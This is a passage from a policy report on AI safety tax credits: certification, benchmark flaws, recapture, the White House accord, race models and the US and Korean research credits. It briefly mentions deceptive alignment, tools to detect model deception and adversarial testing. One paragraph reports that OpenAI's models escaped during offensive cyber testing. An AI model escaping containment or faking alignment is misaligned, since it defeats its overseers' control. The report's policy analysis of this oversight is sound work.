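Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit" for businesses and individuals who subscribe to certified services, for example a 10 percent tax credit per token. Developers commonly charge business customers by the token, which is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A company that bought $1 million worth of tokens would save $100,000 in tax if the provider was certified and nothing if it wasn't.

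Before the customer claims the credit, a certifier would decide which services qualify. Narotzki mentions standards from NIST or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as a possible basis. Arbel proposes testing how well a system resists malicious inputs and autonomous misuse, whether people can interpret its core reasoning, and whether it resists "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. The criteria would start with common-sense requirements, and officials would update them once or twice a year.

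The buyer credit could lead developers to run safety programmes that a flat research credit would not. A 25 percent research credit would not be enough to make a developer run the earlier example of a $10 million testing programme that saves it $2 million and outsiders $30 million. If certification required the programme, the developer would run it whenever being certified was worth more than the $8 million shortfall. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would have the same incentive, just as foreign appliance makers adapted their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

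The cost to the government would depend on AI sales instead of safety spending. On $10 billion of certified sales, it would give up $1 billion, the same as a 25 percent research credit on $4 billion of safety spending. If every leading developer qualified, none would gain an advantage over the others, and the government would only be subsidizing AI use. Developers could also keep part of the discount by raising their prices. A pass mark gives developers no reason to exceed it, except to prepare for its next update.

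The plan then depends on the test, and current tests can disagree badly. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models in quite different orders. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and could compare 18 models on three of them. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. It came last at recognising harmless behaviour on another benchmark, R-Judge, where it correctly cleared only 4 percent of the harmless records. AgentHarm may partly reward weak models, since a model that tries to do harm and fails still gets a good score.

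R-Judge's headline score has another flaw. Models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe, and 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models compared. The same program would score 0.5 on balanced accuracy, no better than guessing. But balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of general knowledge, so a certifier that used it instead would again be rewarding capability.

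These results also weaken Arbel's case for prestige. *Catalytic Regulation* recommends a public leaderboard for safety and a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year. It argues that labs can fake a tax claim but can't consistently fake the achievement needed to top a leaderboard. But on R-Judge, a program that exercises no judgement can outrank real models. A medal awarded by expert judges would be harder to win that way, although it would reward very few labs.

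Timing would also cause problems. Developers release new models several times a year, so a certificate would have to cover either a particular version or the developer's whole process for testing new ones. If a model lost its certificate partway through the year, customers would need to know which of their purchases still qualified.

Some members of Congress have proposed a tax instead of a credit. In August 2026, a group led by Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would tax tokens at a rate linked to unemployment and spend the revenue on job programmes, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

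### Repayment after a failure

Under the 2025 draft, a developer would have to repay tax benefits it had already received if its AI systems later caused "significant safety failures". The IRS could collect the money, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a significant failure. The evidence for that decision would have to come from an investigation like those that follow plane crashes, because no tax form could provide it.

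The law would also have to specify whether the failure must be connected to the work that earned the credit. Suppose a developer claims a credit for research on explaining its models' reasoning, and two years later criminals use one of its models to attack a hospital. The research did not cause the attack and, like the developer's other work, at most failed to prevent it. If the IRS had to prove a connection, it would almost never recover any money.

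Without that requirement, recapture becomes a fine based on how much safety research the developer had claimed. For example, two developers' systems might cause identical failures after one developer received $100 million in safety credits and the other received none because it did no safety research. The first would repay $100 million and the second would pay nothing. The penalties in the 2025 draft could have avoided this perverse result by applying to both.

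The threat of repayment would give the first developer some reason to be careful. If extra testing cut its yearly chance of a triggering failure from 3 percent to 2 percent, it would save an expected $1 million a year in repayments. But the threat also makes the credit less attractive. A 25 percent credit with a one in ten chance of repayment is worth about 22.5 percent, and the credit loses the most value for the developers most likely to have an accident, whose safety work the public most wants to encourage.

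OpenAI's July 2026 accident shows another difficulty with taking back credits. Its models escaped while the company was testing their offensive cyber skills, which is preparedness work that a safety credit might well support. The failure could be traced quite easily to a credit claim, but taking back the credit would punish a developer for running a dangerous-capability test, while a rival that never ran such tests would have nothing to repay.

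Recapture could also discourage developers from reporting incidents honestly. Outsiders often depend on the developer to report what happened, particularly when a failure occurs inside the company or does little visible damage. A developer that could lose $100 million through recapture has a strong reason to describe an incident as minor or to delay reporting it until the investigation is complete. Staff may also write less down, which would weaken the documentation that the research credit relies on.

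Congress could reduce these problems by tying repayment to conduct instead of accidents. A developer would lose its credits if it falsified records, ignored its own published safeguards or concealed an incident, but would keep them if it promptly reported a failure. Investigators could prove such misconduct more easily than a link between a research project and a disaster. Repayment would then protect the integrity of the credit, while liability or a separate tax would address the harm itself.

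Recapture would be an unreliable way to fund public safety research, because it would raise nothing in a year without failures and perhaps a large sum after a catastrophe. An ordinary appropriation would better serve researchers who need steady salaries to build better benchmarks.

### Are incentives the feasible option?

Arbel argues that senators can support tax credits without calling for limits on American companies, because the credits impose no compliance costs and do not slow development. The argument fits the research credit better than the rest of the plan, since certification would cost developers money and recapture would expose them to a new liability.

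Events since April have given the argument mixed support. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *AISN #83* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These commitments were all voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

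In December the administration and the companies added deadlines to their accord. The companies would create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord remained nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

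Arbel was therefore right that Washington would hesitate to impose binding rules. But the government obtained promises of safety teams and audits without offering a tax credit. The companies may have wanted to avoid regulation or reassure the public, and either motive costs the treasury nothing. They may not keep the promises, though, and OpenAI's disputed pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team is a reason for caution.

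Binding rules now look possible too. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. The three bills described earlier would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. None has become law, and they may well fail.

The same is true of the incentives, however. Congress left ARI's credit out of a large tax bill in 2025, when Republicans were eager to cut taxes and had little interest in regulating AI. Those conditions were about as favorable as a safety credit could get. A credit may still be easier to pass than a strict mandate, but its supporters have not yet shown that it is.

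*Catalytic Regulation* presents incentives as a way to develop safety practices that later mandates could adopt, not as a permanent substitute for rules. Another essay by Arbel, listed on AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel* page, argues for giving the government the right to pause AI.

### Paying for what the law requires

If mandates take effect, Congress will have to decide what purpose the credit still serves. Suppose a developer spends $12 million a year on safety testing and a new law requires $20 million. The developer must spend another $8 million with or without the credit. If the government enforces the law, a 25 percent credit on all of the developer's testing would cost the public $5 million a year and produce no additional testing.

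A credit could still help in some cases. If enforcement is weak, lowering the cost of compliance may persuade some developers to comply. A small company might need help with a fixed cost that a large one could easily afford. Supporters of a mandate might also offer a credit to win votes for it, in which case the $5 million would go toward getting the law passed.

Congress could pay only for extra work by setting the credit's baseline at the legal minimum. The developer in the example would then receive nothing for the first $20 million and 25 cents for each dollar after that. This is simple if the law requires a certain amount of spending, but much harder if it requires a result, such as showing that a model can't help someone build a weapon. The IRS would have to estimate how much the developer needed to spend to meet that standard, and the developer would have an incentive to argue that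 it needed very little.

The accord is a less clear case. Its signatories have already promised to hire auditors, so a credit for audits in 2027 would mostly pay them to keep that promise. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when competition intensifies, and a credit would make keeping it slightly cheaper. Congress could offer the credit for audits that go beyond the accord, or to developers that never signed it, and end it for any practice that later becomes compulsory.

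## What economic models predict when AI developers compete

A tax credit that changes one company's safety spending also changes what its customers and rivals do, and their reactions can strengthen or cancel the credit's effect. The examples so far have mostly left out these reactions. Several economic models describe them, but none estimates the effect of a real subsidy on a real AI company, so the models are most useful for working out which facts would determine whether a credit succeeds.

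### One provider and many clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company trains a large language model and several competing firms pay to use it. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies that offer customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency can reduce that risk by training the chatbot further on its own data, and the model provider can reduce it for every agency at once by training the underlying model better.

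The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each client over the fee. The clients then choose how much extra training to do themselves and how much to sell. In the basic version, accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it still has a reason to prevent them because clients will pay more for a safer model.

Tsoy measures safety training in data points. The more data there is, the less the client loses to accidents on each unit it sells:

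preventable accident cost = b ÷ (safety data)^β

This is mathematically the same as a formula that the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed in 2002 for security breaches. A client keeps adding data until one more point costs as much as it saves, which happens when the total reaches

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The symbols mean the following:

- k_m is the total safety data a client wants behind its product, counting whatever is useful in the provider's data
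- β is how quickly extra data reduces accidents (if β is 1, doubling the data halves the preventable cost)
- b is the preventable accident cost per unit sold when the model has only its baseline safety training
- A is how much profit the client loses when its cost per unit rises by one
- λ is what the client pays to collect one data point and train on it

If the provider has supplied less than k_m, the client makes up the difference. If the provider has supplied more, the client does no safety training of its own.

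A 25 percent subsidy to clients cuts λ to three quarters of its old value. With β equal to 1, k_m rises by a factor of the square root of 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 15 percent. This implies a price elasticity of one half, which follows from the value chosen for β, whereas economists have measured elasticities for real research credits.

A subsidy can increase training more but improve safety less, depending on β. If β is 0.5, the same subsidy raises total data by 21 percent but cuts preventable accident costs by only 9 percent, because the extra data does less good. If β is 2, data rises by 10 percent and those costs fall by 17 percent. A government that judged its credit only by the extra spending would rate it higher in the first case, even though it reduces accident costs less.

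The provider reacts too. Suppose β is 1 and each client wants 100 units of safety training, of which the provider supplies 40. Suppose also that the usefulness of the provider's data to clients grows with the square root of its quantity. Tsoy's formulas then give these results:

| Policy | Useful training from the provider | Each client's own training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 40 | 60 | 100 |
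| 25% subsidy to clients | 30 | 85 | 115 |
| 25% subsidy to the provider | 53 | 47 | 100 |

When clients can train cheaply themselves, they pay less for the provider's training, so the provider does less of it. Each client adds 25 units of training, but 10 of them only replace what the provider has stopped doing. The clients' tax claims would show their training rising by 42 percent, nearly three times the true gain.

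Subsidising the provider changes who does the work but leaves the total at 100. This matters for ARI's credit, which would go to developers of AI models, the providers in this example. The subsidy would not make the chatbots any safer, but it could save the industry money, since one provider's training serves every client.

The result reverses when the provider already does so much safety training that clients do none. Tsoy finds this more likely when there are many clients, because the provider earns something from each of them on the same data. In that case, a 25 percent subsidy to the provider would raise total safety training by about 10 percent under the assumptions above, and a small subsidy to clients would have no effect. In the example in the table, the provider does all the safety training once its subsidy reaches 60 percent, and only a subsidy above that level raises the total.

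Competition among clients improves safety in this model. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others, so clients generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may do too little safety training because it gives up part of the value it creates when it bargains with clients. Moving existing liability from clients to the provider would not fix this, since the provider would recover the cost through higher fees. A legal minimum would raise safety without a subsidy, but Tsoy warns that a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

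*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a similar supply chain and finds that a weak safety rule for clients alone can leave products less safe than no rule at all. The provider cuts its own safety work because it knows that clients must meet the rule regardless. Tsoy finds no such fall in safety and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost formula and to the fact that they don't model competition between clients directly. Laufer and colleagues study rules, not subsidies, but the table shows the same kind of cut by the provider. Under other assumptions, that cut might be large enough to cancel the clients' gains.

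Tsoy's model covers failures such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, which become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. It excludes catastrophic risk. Firms already lose customers or pay fines over many of the failures it covers. The formula for k_m has no term for damage to anyone else, so it offers little evidence about the external harm that is the main argument for a safety credit.

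### A race between developers

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes the risk of catastrophe in a model where developers compete for a single prize. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer that outperforms its rivals is more likely to win, but a disaster would eliminate the prize and impose a cost on every developer.

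Two formulas connect computing power to the results. (Some of the letters are the same as Tsoy's, but they have different meanings here.)

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

A and B measure productivity, while α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more compute. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as systems become more capable. If θ is zero, a powerful system is no harder to make safe than a weak one.

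Jensen and colleagues first consider compute becoming cheaper for everyone. Among identical developers, this makes the race safer only when θ is less than α ÷ β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and every developer doubles its compute for both purposes. The odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). They improve by 19 percent if θ is 0.5, but worsen by 16 percent if θ is 1.5, even though developers have doubled their safety effort.

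A safety credit is meant to lower the price of safety work but not of performance. If a developer can relabel most of its computing as safety work, the credit becomes a general discount on compute, and the public could be paying to make the race more dangerous.

Even if developers claimed the credit honestly, it might speed up development. The prize for winning the race survives only if there is no disaster, so it is worth more when disasters are less likely. A credit that made the race safer would therefore give developers somewhat more reason to pursue the prize, and faster development could offset some of the safety gain. Jensen and colleagues did not calculate the size of this effect because they studied the price of all compute together.

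Economic modeling suggests that discounting compute for only the more careful of two developers can increase the danger. The discount makes that developer a stronger competitor, so its rival moves resources from safety to performance to catch up. The careful developer may not be able to make up for the added risk. Suppose its own chance of avoiding disaster rises from 95 to 96 percent while its rival's falls from 90 to 85 percent. The chance that neither causes a disaster then falls from 85.5 to 81.6 percent.

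Helping the reckless developer can work better than helping the careful one. If the reckless developer has a lead, it faces less pressure to cut corners, and the careful developer will not sacrifice much safety to keep up.

Whether it is better to help the more careful developer or its rival depends on why the developer is careful. If it believes safety is difficult and its rival believes safety is trivially easy, helping the careful developer is better, provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When their beliefs differ less, helping either one can be better. If the developer is careful only because it considers a disaster worse than its rival does, helping the rival is better in many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried. They solved the model by computer for selected values and did not prove these results in general.

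In their model, a huge subsidy for one developer avoids the problem. The rival can no longer compete, so the leader can spend heavily on safety without worrying about performance. But this result assumes that developers care only about winning and gain nothing from building advanced AI sooner. It also requires the government to choose a winner, which neither ARI nor Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose.

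Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, gives little support to changing compute prices alone and suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The buyer credit in Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan is closer to such a discount than a research credit is, if certifiers can find a meaningful safety test.

### The number of racers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. This is the model behind the earlier finding that firms move resources from safety to speed as rivals enter. In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as their number stays below a critical level. If more firms enter, they all still race, even though they expect AGI to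 do them more harm than good.

Developers compete because staying out offers no protection. If a rival's system causes a catastrophe, a firm suffers whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the same reasoning to deploying a system. A loss that falls equally on both sides does not affect the choice between moving first and moving second, however large the loss is. A safety credit does little to change that choice, because it reduces the cost of testing but does not compensate a developer for the time it loses while testing.

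In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the policy closest to a subsidy is an increase in each firm's resources, which always brings AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical number, more resources can also reduce the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because developers can pursue both safety and speed, but with more firms than that, they raise the risk. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a government might therefore limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. It is unclear whether the industry is now above or below the critical number.

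They also consider mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project, but not a tax credit for safety work alone. They find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

This seems to contradict Jensen and colleagues, who found that helping a careful developer can push its rival into taking more risk. But a discount on compute speeds up the careful developer, which makes the rival hurry, while a commitment slows it down and eases the pressure on the rival. A credit for genuine safety work does neither directly, but it would act more like the discount if it freed money for performance work. A government could reduce this danger by paying only for safety work that the developer has committed to finish before releasing its next model.

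### When a subsidy attracts more polluters

The environmental economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates studied a related problem in *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (1988), which compares charging firms for pollution with paying them to reduce it. A factory that pays $100 for each tonne it emits has the same reason to cut a tonne as one that receives $100 for each tonne it cuts. But the charge lowers profits while the payment raises them, which over time affects how many factories there are.

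Suppose 100 factories each emit 10 tonnes, and either policy leads each of them to cut to 8. If the charge also drives 10 factories out of business, total pollution falls from 1,000 tonnes to 720. If the payment attracts 30 new factories, total pollution rises to 1,040 tonnes, even though each factory emits less.

This is unlikely to happen with frontier AI developers in the same way. If 6 percent of a new developer's research budget (in line with Anthropic's estimate for compute) qualified for a 25 percent credit, the credit would be worth 1.5 percent of that budget. Few people would start a company that needs billions of dollars because of a credit that small. Small firms that adapt existing models are cheap to start, so the credit could matter more to them, particularly if it were refundable.

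A more likely problem is that existing developers would do more of the work that creates the risk. OpenAI's monitoring overhead, for example, is 20 percent, so a 25 percent credit for monitoring would lower the total compute cost of the risky work by about 4 percent. If OpenAI would have done the monitoring anyway, the credit would only make the risky work cheaper.

Tsoy finds a mild form of this even with everyday accidents. Safety training lowers clients' costs, so they sell more, and higher sales bring more of the accidents that training cannot prevent. When such accidents do enough harm to consumers, the best amount of safety training can be lower.

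If a credit did attract another frontier developer, the harm could be worse than with a factory. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. With three developers, the chance that none causes one is 86 percent, and with four it is 81 percent. In the race models, the newcomer would also push the others to move faster.

A newcomer that publishes good safety research might, however, reduce the total risk, because a published method can help every developer, whereas a filter cleans only one factory's smoke. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also produce too little entry, because firms wait to learn from others' experiments.

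The alternatives also have problems. Spulber (1985) showed that pollution limits for each firm can also lead to too many firms and too much total pollution, so a minimum safety standard might not solve the problem. A tax on harm requires measuring the harm, which is hard for a disaster that has not happened. Jensen and colleagues also describe a 2021 model by Han and others in which taxing unsafe AI development and subsidizing safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes can suppress useful innovation.

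A government could pay part of the cost of safety and also tax AI output or computing power. This would make safety cheaper relative to capability without making the whole business more profitable.

### What the predictions depend on

All of these models predict that other firms will respond to a subsidy, so its effect on the recipient is a poor guide to its total effect. Clients may cut back, rivals may take less care over safety, and new firms may enter. An evaluation that compared companies claiming a credit with companies that did not could miss these responses. If a rival cut its safety spending in response, the recipient would look better by comparison, and the evaluation might count that harm as a benefit of the credit.

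The models make different predictions about how competition affects safety. In Tsoy's model, adding rival providers lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment. In the race models, adding developers increases the danger. The results differ because accidents in Tsoy's model are mostly small and hurt the firm whose product caused them, and there is no prize for finishing first. Both kinds of model could be right about different failures of the same AI system. But markets already punish the failures that fit Tsoy's model, so the case for spending public money on them is weaker.

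For catastrophic failures, much depends on θ, which probably varies with the danger. The mixed correlations in the safetywashing study do not measure θ directly, but they suggest that cheaper compute might help with some problems and aggravate others. This is an argument for limiting a credit to the problems that cheaper compute might aggravate.

None of these models fully represents the policy that ARI proposed. Tsoy studies a subsidy limited to safety but leaves out catastrophe. The two race models include catastrophe but subsidise a developer's resources in general. A model that included both catastrophe and a safety-only subsidy could help show whether the credit would slow a race or mainly lower the cost of racing.

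### How much a society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers how much safety spending would be enough, using the approach a government might take to road safety. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual American GDP per person.

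In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

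The table shows how the answer changes when Jones alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption that changes | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
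| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk of zero to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the simulations, but zero in a third of them.

In Jones's main case, the best amount to spend would fall to zero if either the risk or the effectiveness of spending were about a third as large. Nobody has measured either one, and effectiveness is especially uncertain if talent is scarcer than money. Jones also assumes that a single decision-maker chooses for the whole society. If rival developers responded to safer methods by developing AI faster, each dollar would remove less risk than Jones assumes.

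Still, current budgets are far below these numbers. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). Anthropic spends a little over $1 billion a year on safety, by the rough estimate given earlier. Even a tenth of Jones's figure would be far more than any likely total for the whole industry.

A tax credit could not close a gap of that size. In Tsoy's formula with β equal to 1, doubling total safety training requires a 75 percent subsidy, and a tenfold increase requires 99 percent. The formula excludes catastrophic risk, and real developers may respond more strongly than it predicts. But a 99 percent subsidy would effectively be a government programme, so officials might as well choose the projects themselves.

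Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and using the money for safety research. This would combine a subsidy with a tax, much as the pollution example suggests. The tax would also make compute more expensive. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, more expensive compute makes identical developers safer only if safety becomes difficult enough as performance grows. Otherwise, the tax itself would reduce safety, and the research it funded would have to offset that loss before improving safety overall.

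## Research credits that already cover AI safety work in the United States and South Korea

The United States and South Korea already pay for some AI safety research through general research tax credits. The American credit dates from 1981, and Congress extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit*. South Korea's credit is far more generous to AI, and since 2025 it has covered one kind of safety research.

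### What the American credit is worth

Companies claim the credit under section 41 of the tax code and can choose between two formulas. The regular credit is 20 percent of qualifying research spending above a base amount, according to the official text on govinfo. The base depends on the company's past ratio of research spending to sales, but it can't be less than half of the current year's qualifying research spending. Nearly all firms have the minimum base, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). For these firms, an extra dollar of research spending raises the base by 50 cents, so it earns a credit of 10 cents instead of 20.

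The other formula, the alternative simplified credit, pays 14 percent of qualifying research above half of the company's average for the previous three years. (The rate is 6 percent for companies without a research record over those years.) Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on qualifying research this year and averaged $1 billion a year over the previous three. Its credit, in millions of dollars, is

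0.14 × (2,000 − 0.5 × 1,000) = 210

Now suppose the developer adds a $10 million safety project. This year's credit rises by $1.4 million. But the project also raises the three-year average by $3.33 million in each of the next three years. Half of that counts towards the base, so the developer loses about $233,000 of credit each year. At a 10 percent discount rate, the project's net credit in millions of dollars is

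1.4 − 0.233 × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³) = 0.82

The advertised 14 percent is therefore worth 8.2 percent. The Congressional Research Service calculates the same figure as an average across both formulas, and puts the simplified credit alone at about 8 percent. A company must also subtract the credit from its research deduction or accept a smaller credit, which lowers the gain in this example to about 6.5 percent. Cooper (2026), in *Businesses Seek Clarity On R&D Credit Post-GOP Tax Law*, reported that businesses were still working out how to apply that rule after the 2025 tax law.

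This is still more than the 2.3 percent that a growing developer would get from ARI's credit if it covered only increases over the previous year. The difference comes from the baseline, which for the simplified credit is half of average spending over the previous three years. But most of the $210 million pays for research the developer was going to do anyway. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the credit targets new research no better than a flat credit would.

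With an 8.2 percent credit, a developer would run a $10 million testing programme that saves it $9.2 million, but not the one in the earlier example, which saves it $8 million.

The credit comes on top of the immediate deduction for domestic research costs, which Congress restored in 2025 (Holtzman and Sylvia-Casimir, 2026, *OBBBA, the Research Credit, and Section 174*). Research abroad qualifies for neither. An American company with an alignment team in London can't claim the credit for the team's salaries and must deduct them over 15 years.

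Salaries and rented computing power count towards the credit, but buying chips or buildings generally doesn't. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud provider can therefore claim for a large testing run, while one that owns its data centres can't claim for the hardware. Only 65 percent of payments to contractors count. If a developer pays an outside lab $10 million to attack its model, $6.5 million of that counts, whereas the whole salary of an employee doing the same work would count. The real gap is smaller because the lab's fee also covers its profit and management costs, but the lower rate is still odd for safety work, where outsiders' findings are usually more credible.

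### Which safety work qualifies

To qualify under section 41, research has to pass four tests:

- its cost must count as a domestic research expense for the deduction
- it must seek technological information, drawing on a field such as computer science or engineering
- the company must intend to use the results in a new or improved product, process, technique or piece of software of its own
- at least 80 percent of the activity must be part of a process of experimentation, in which the company compares ways to improve function, performance, reliability or quality

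The exclusions most relevant to AI safety are routine quality-control testing, research done after a product is ready for sale, social science, and most software for a company's own administration.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs, has a strong claim to the credit. For example, a team might build a tool to detect deception and use it to make the company's next model more reliable. The work draws on computer science, the team has to try several methods without knowing which will succeed, and the result goes into a product. Neither failure nor publishing the findings would disqualify the project. The third test is harder for basic research to meet. A study of how neural networks store information, with no planned use in the company's own models, might be less likely to earn the credit even if it did more for the field.

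Adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a model misbehave, may or may not qualify for the US credit, depending on how it is done. If staff find a weakness, retrain the model and attack it again, the testing is part of a process of experimentation and probably qualifies. If they run a standard set of attacks on a finished model to confirm that it meets a fixed threshold, the IRS could exclude the testing as routine quality control. The developer could reasonably reply that Treasury regulations distinguish checking whether individual units meet a specification from testing whether a design is appropriate, and that every new model is a new design. Safety advocates broadly want testing to become standard across the industry, but this argument would weaken as that happens.

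Tests for dangerous capabilities are more likely to be denied the credit. A developer may test whether a model can help someone build a weapon solely to decide whether to release the model. Unless the developer uses the result to change the model or its safeguards, the test is hard to describe as a comparison of designs. Studies of whether a model can manipulate people may also be excluded as social science. Spending on monitoring after release, such as on the OpenAI system that adds 20 percent to computing costs, is mostly an operating expense.

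Spending to protect a model's weights has one of the weakest claims to the US research credit. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Most of the cost of guarding them goes on equipment, access controls and security staff, none of which is research. A developer that bought a proven security product would get no credit for it. A company that invented a new way to stop large files from leaving its data centre could have a claim, but the IRS might apply the stricter test that Treasury regulations set for software used in administrative functions, which include security services. The company would then have to show, among other things, that its software is highly innovative and that nothing suitable is for sale.

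Governance work would have the most trouble qualifying of the eight areas on ARI's list, because section 41 also excludes research on management techniques. A safety-only credit could fill some of these gaps, but Congress would have to write a new definition of qualifying work, because raising the section 41 rate for safety would still leave out most security work and much preparedness work.

Companies claim the credit on Form 6765, according to The Tax Adviser. The form has no separate line for safety research, so nobody outside the IRS can tell how much of it the credit now supports.

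### South Korea's strategic technology credit

South Korea offers higher tax credit rates for research on what it calls national strategic technologies, which include semiconductors, batteries and vaccines. The National Assembly added AI to the group in February 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Tax Law to Boost Private AI Investment Passes National Assembly*. The change raised the credit for AI research from 20–40 percent to 30–50 percent.

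The detailed list of eligible technologies is in an annex to the law's enforcement decree. The older AI list had five groups, such as language understanding and visual understanding. It did not reflect generative AI or AI agents, which left companies unsure what they could claim, according to a study for the finance ministry, SeoulTech's *인공지능 연구개발, 투자 촉진을 위한 합리적 지원 방안 검토*. In July 2025 the ministry announced five new categories, as Asia Business Daily's *Expanded AI Tax Benefits... Tax Credits for K-Webtoon Production Costs* (2025) reported:

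- generative AI, including the development of foundation models
- agent AI, which acts autonomously and can operate machinery
- advanced learning and inference, including reinforcement learning
- low-power, high-efficiency computing
- human-centered AI, which helps people understand how AI makes decisions

Interpretability research fits the last category well, but so does a tool that explains to bank customers why an algorithm refused them a loan, which has little to do with losing control of advanced AI. The government's description does not mention adversarial testing, dangerous capabilities or the security of model weights. Alignment work that uses reinforcement learning could probably qualify under advanced learning, as could reinforcement learning that only makes a model more capable.

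The rates depend on the firm's size and the type of research. The claim form in a draft rule from the Ministry of Economy and Finance, *조세특례제한법 시행규칙 일부개정령안*, lists the rates for ordinary research.

| Type of research | Small firms | Mid-sized firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategic technology | 40–50% | 30–40% | 30–40% |
| New growth technology (AI's former group) | 30–40% | 20–30% | 20–30% |
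| Ordinary research, paid on all spending | 25% | 8% | Up to 2% |
| Ordinary research, paid on the increase over last year | 50% | 40% | 25% |

For ordinary research, firms choose one of the last two rows. The form doesn't let a company use the last row if its spending last year was below its average for the previous four years. This rule would have improved ARI's proposal. Under it, the developer in the earlier example that alternated between $40 million and $60 million would get nothing for its increases, because each one would follow a year of below-average spending.

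The strategic credit has no such baseline, so it applies to all eligible research. A large company that spent 10 billion won on eligible interpretability research would receive 3 billion to 4 billion won, or 30 to 40 percent, while the American credit would typically be worth about 8 percent. The higher rates last until the end of 2029, according to a guide from the Ministry of SMEs and Startups, *연구 및 인력개발비에 대한 세액공제*. No public figures appear to exist on how much companies have claimed for human-centered AI.

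Since then the government has mostly extended help for building AI. A decree published in February 2026 added the cost of certain AI data to the research credit, according to Bloomberg Tax's *South Korea Gazettes Presidential Decree Amending Enforcement of Restriction of Special Taxation* (2026). DigitalToday reports that companies can recover up to 40 percent of their spending on training data, or 50 percent if they are small or medium-sized, and that the credit already covered cloud computing fees. Large companies can also claim 15 percent of their investment in AI data centres.

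Cheaper data could also improve safety. In Tsoy's model, firms reduce accidents by training on more safety data, and a 40 percent discount would lead a client that does its own training to use about 29 percent more of it when β is 1. But a Korean company gets the same discount on data that only makes its model more capable.

### Why equal rates leave the balance unchanged

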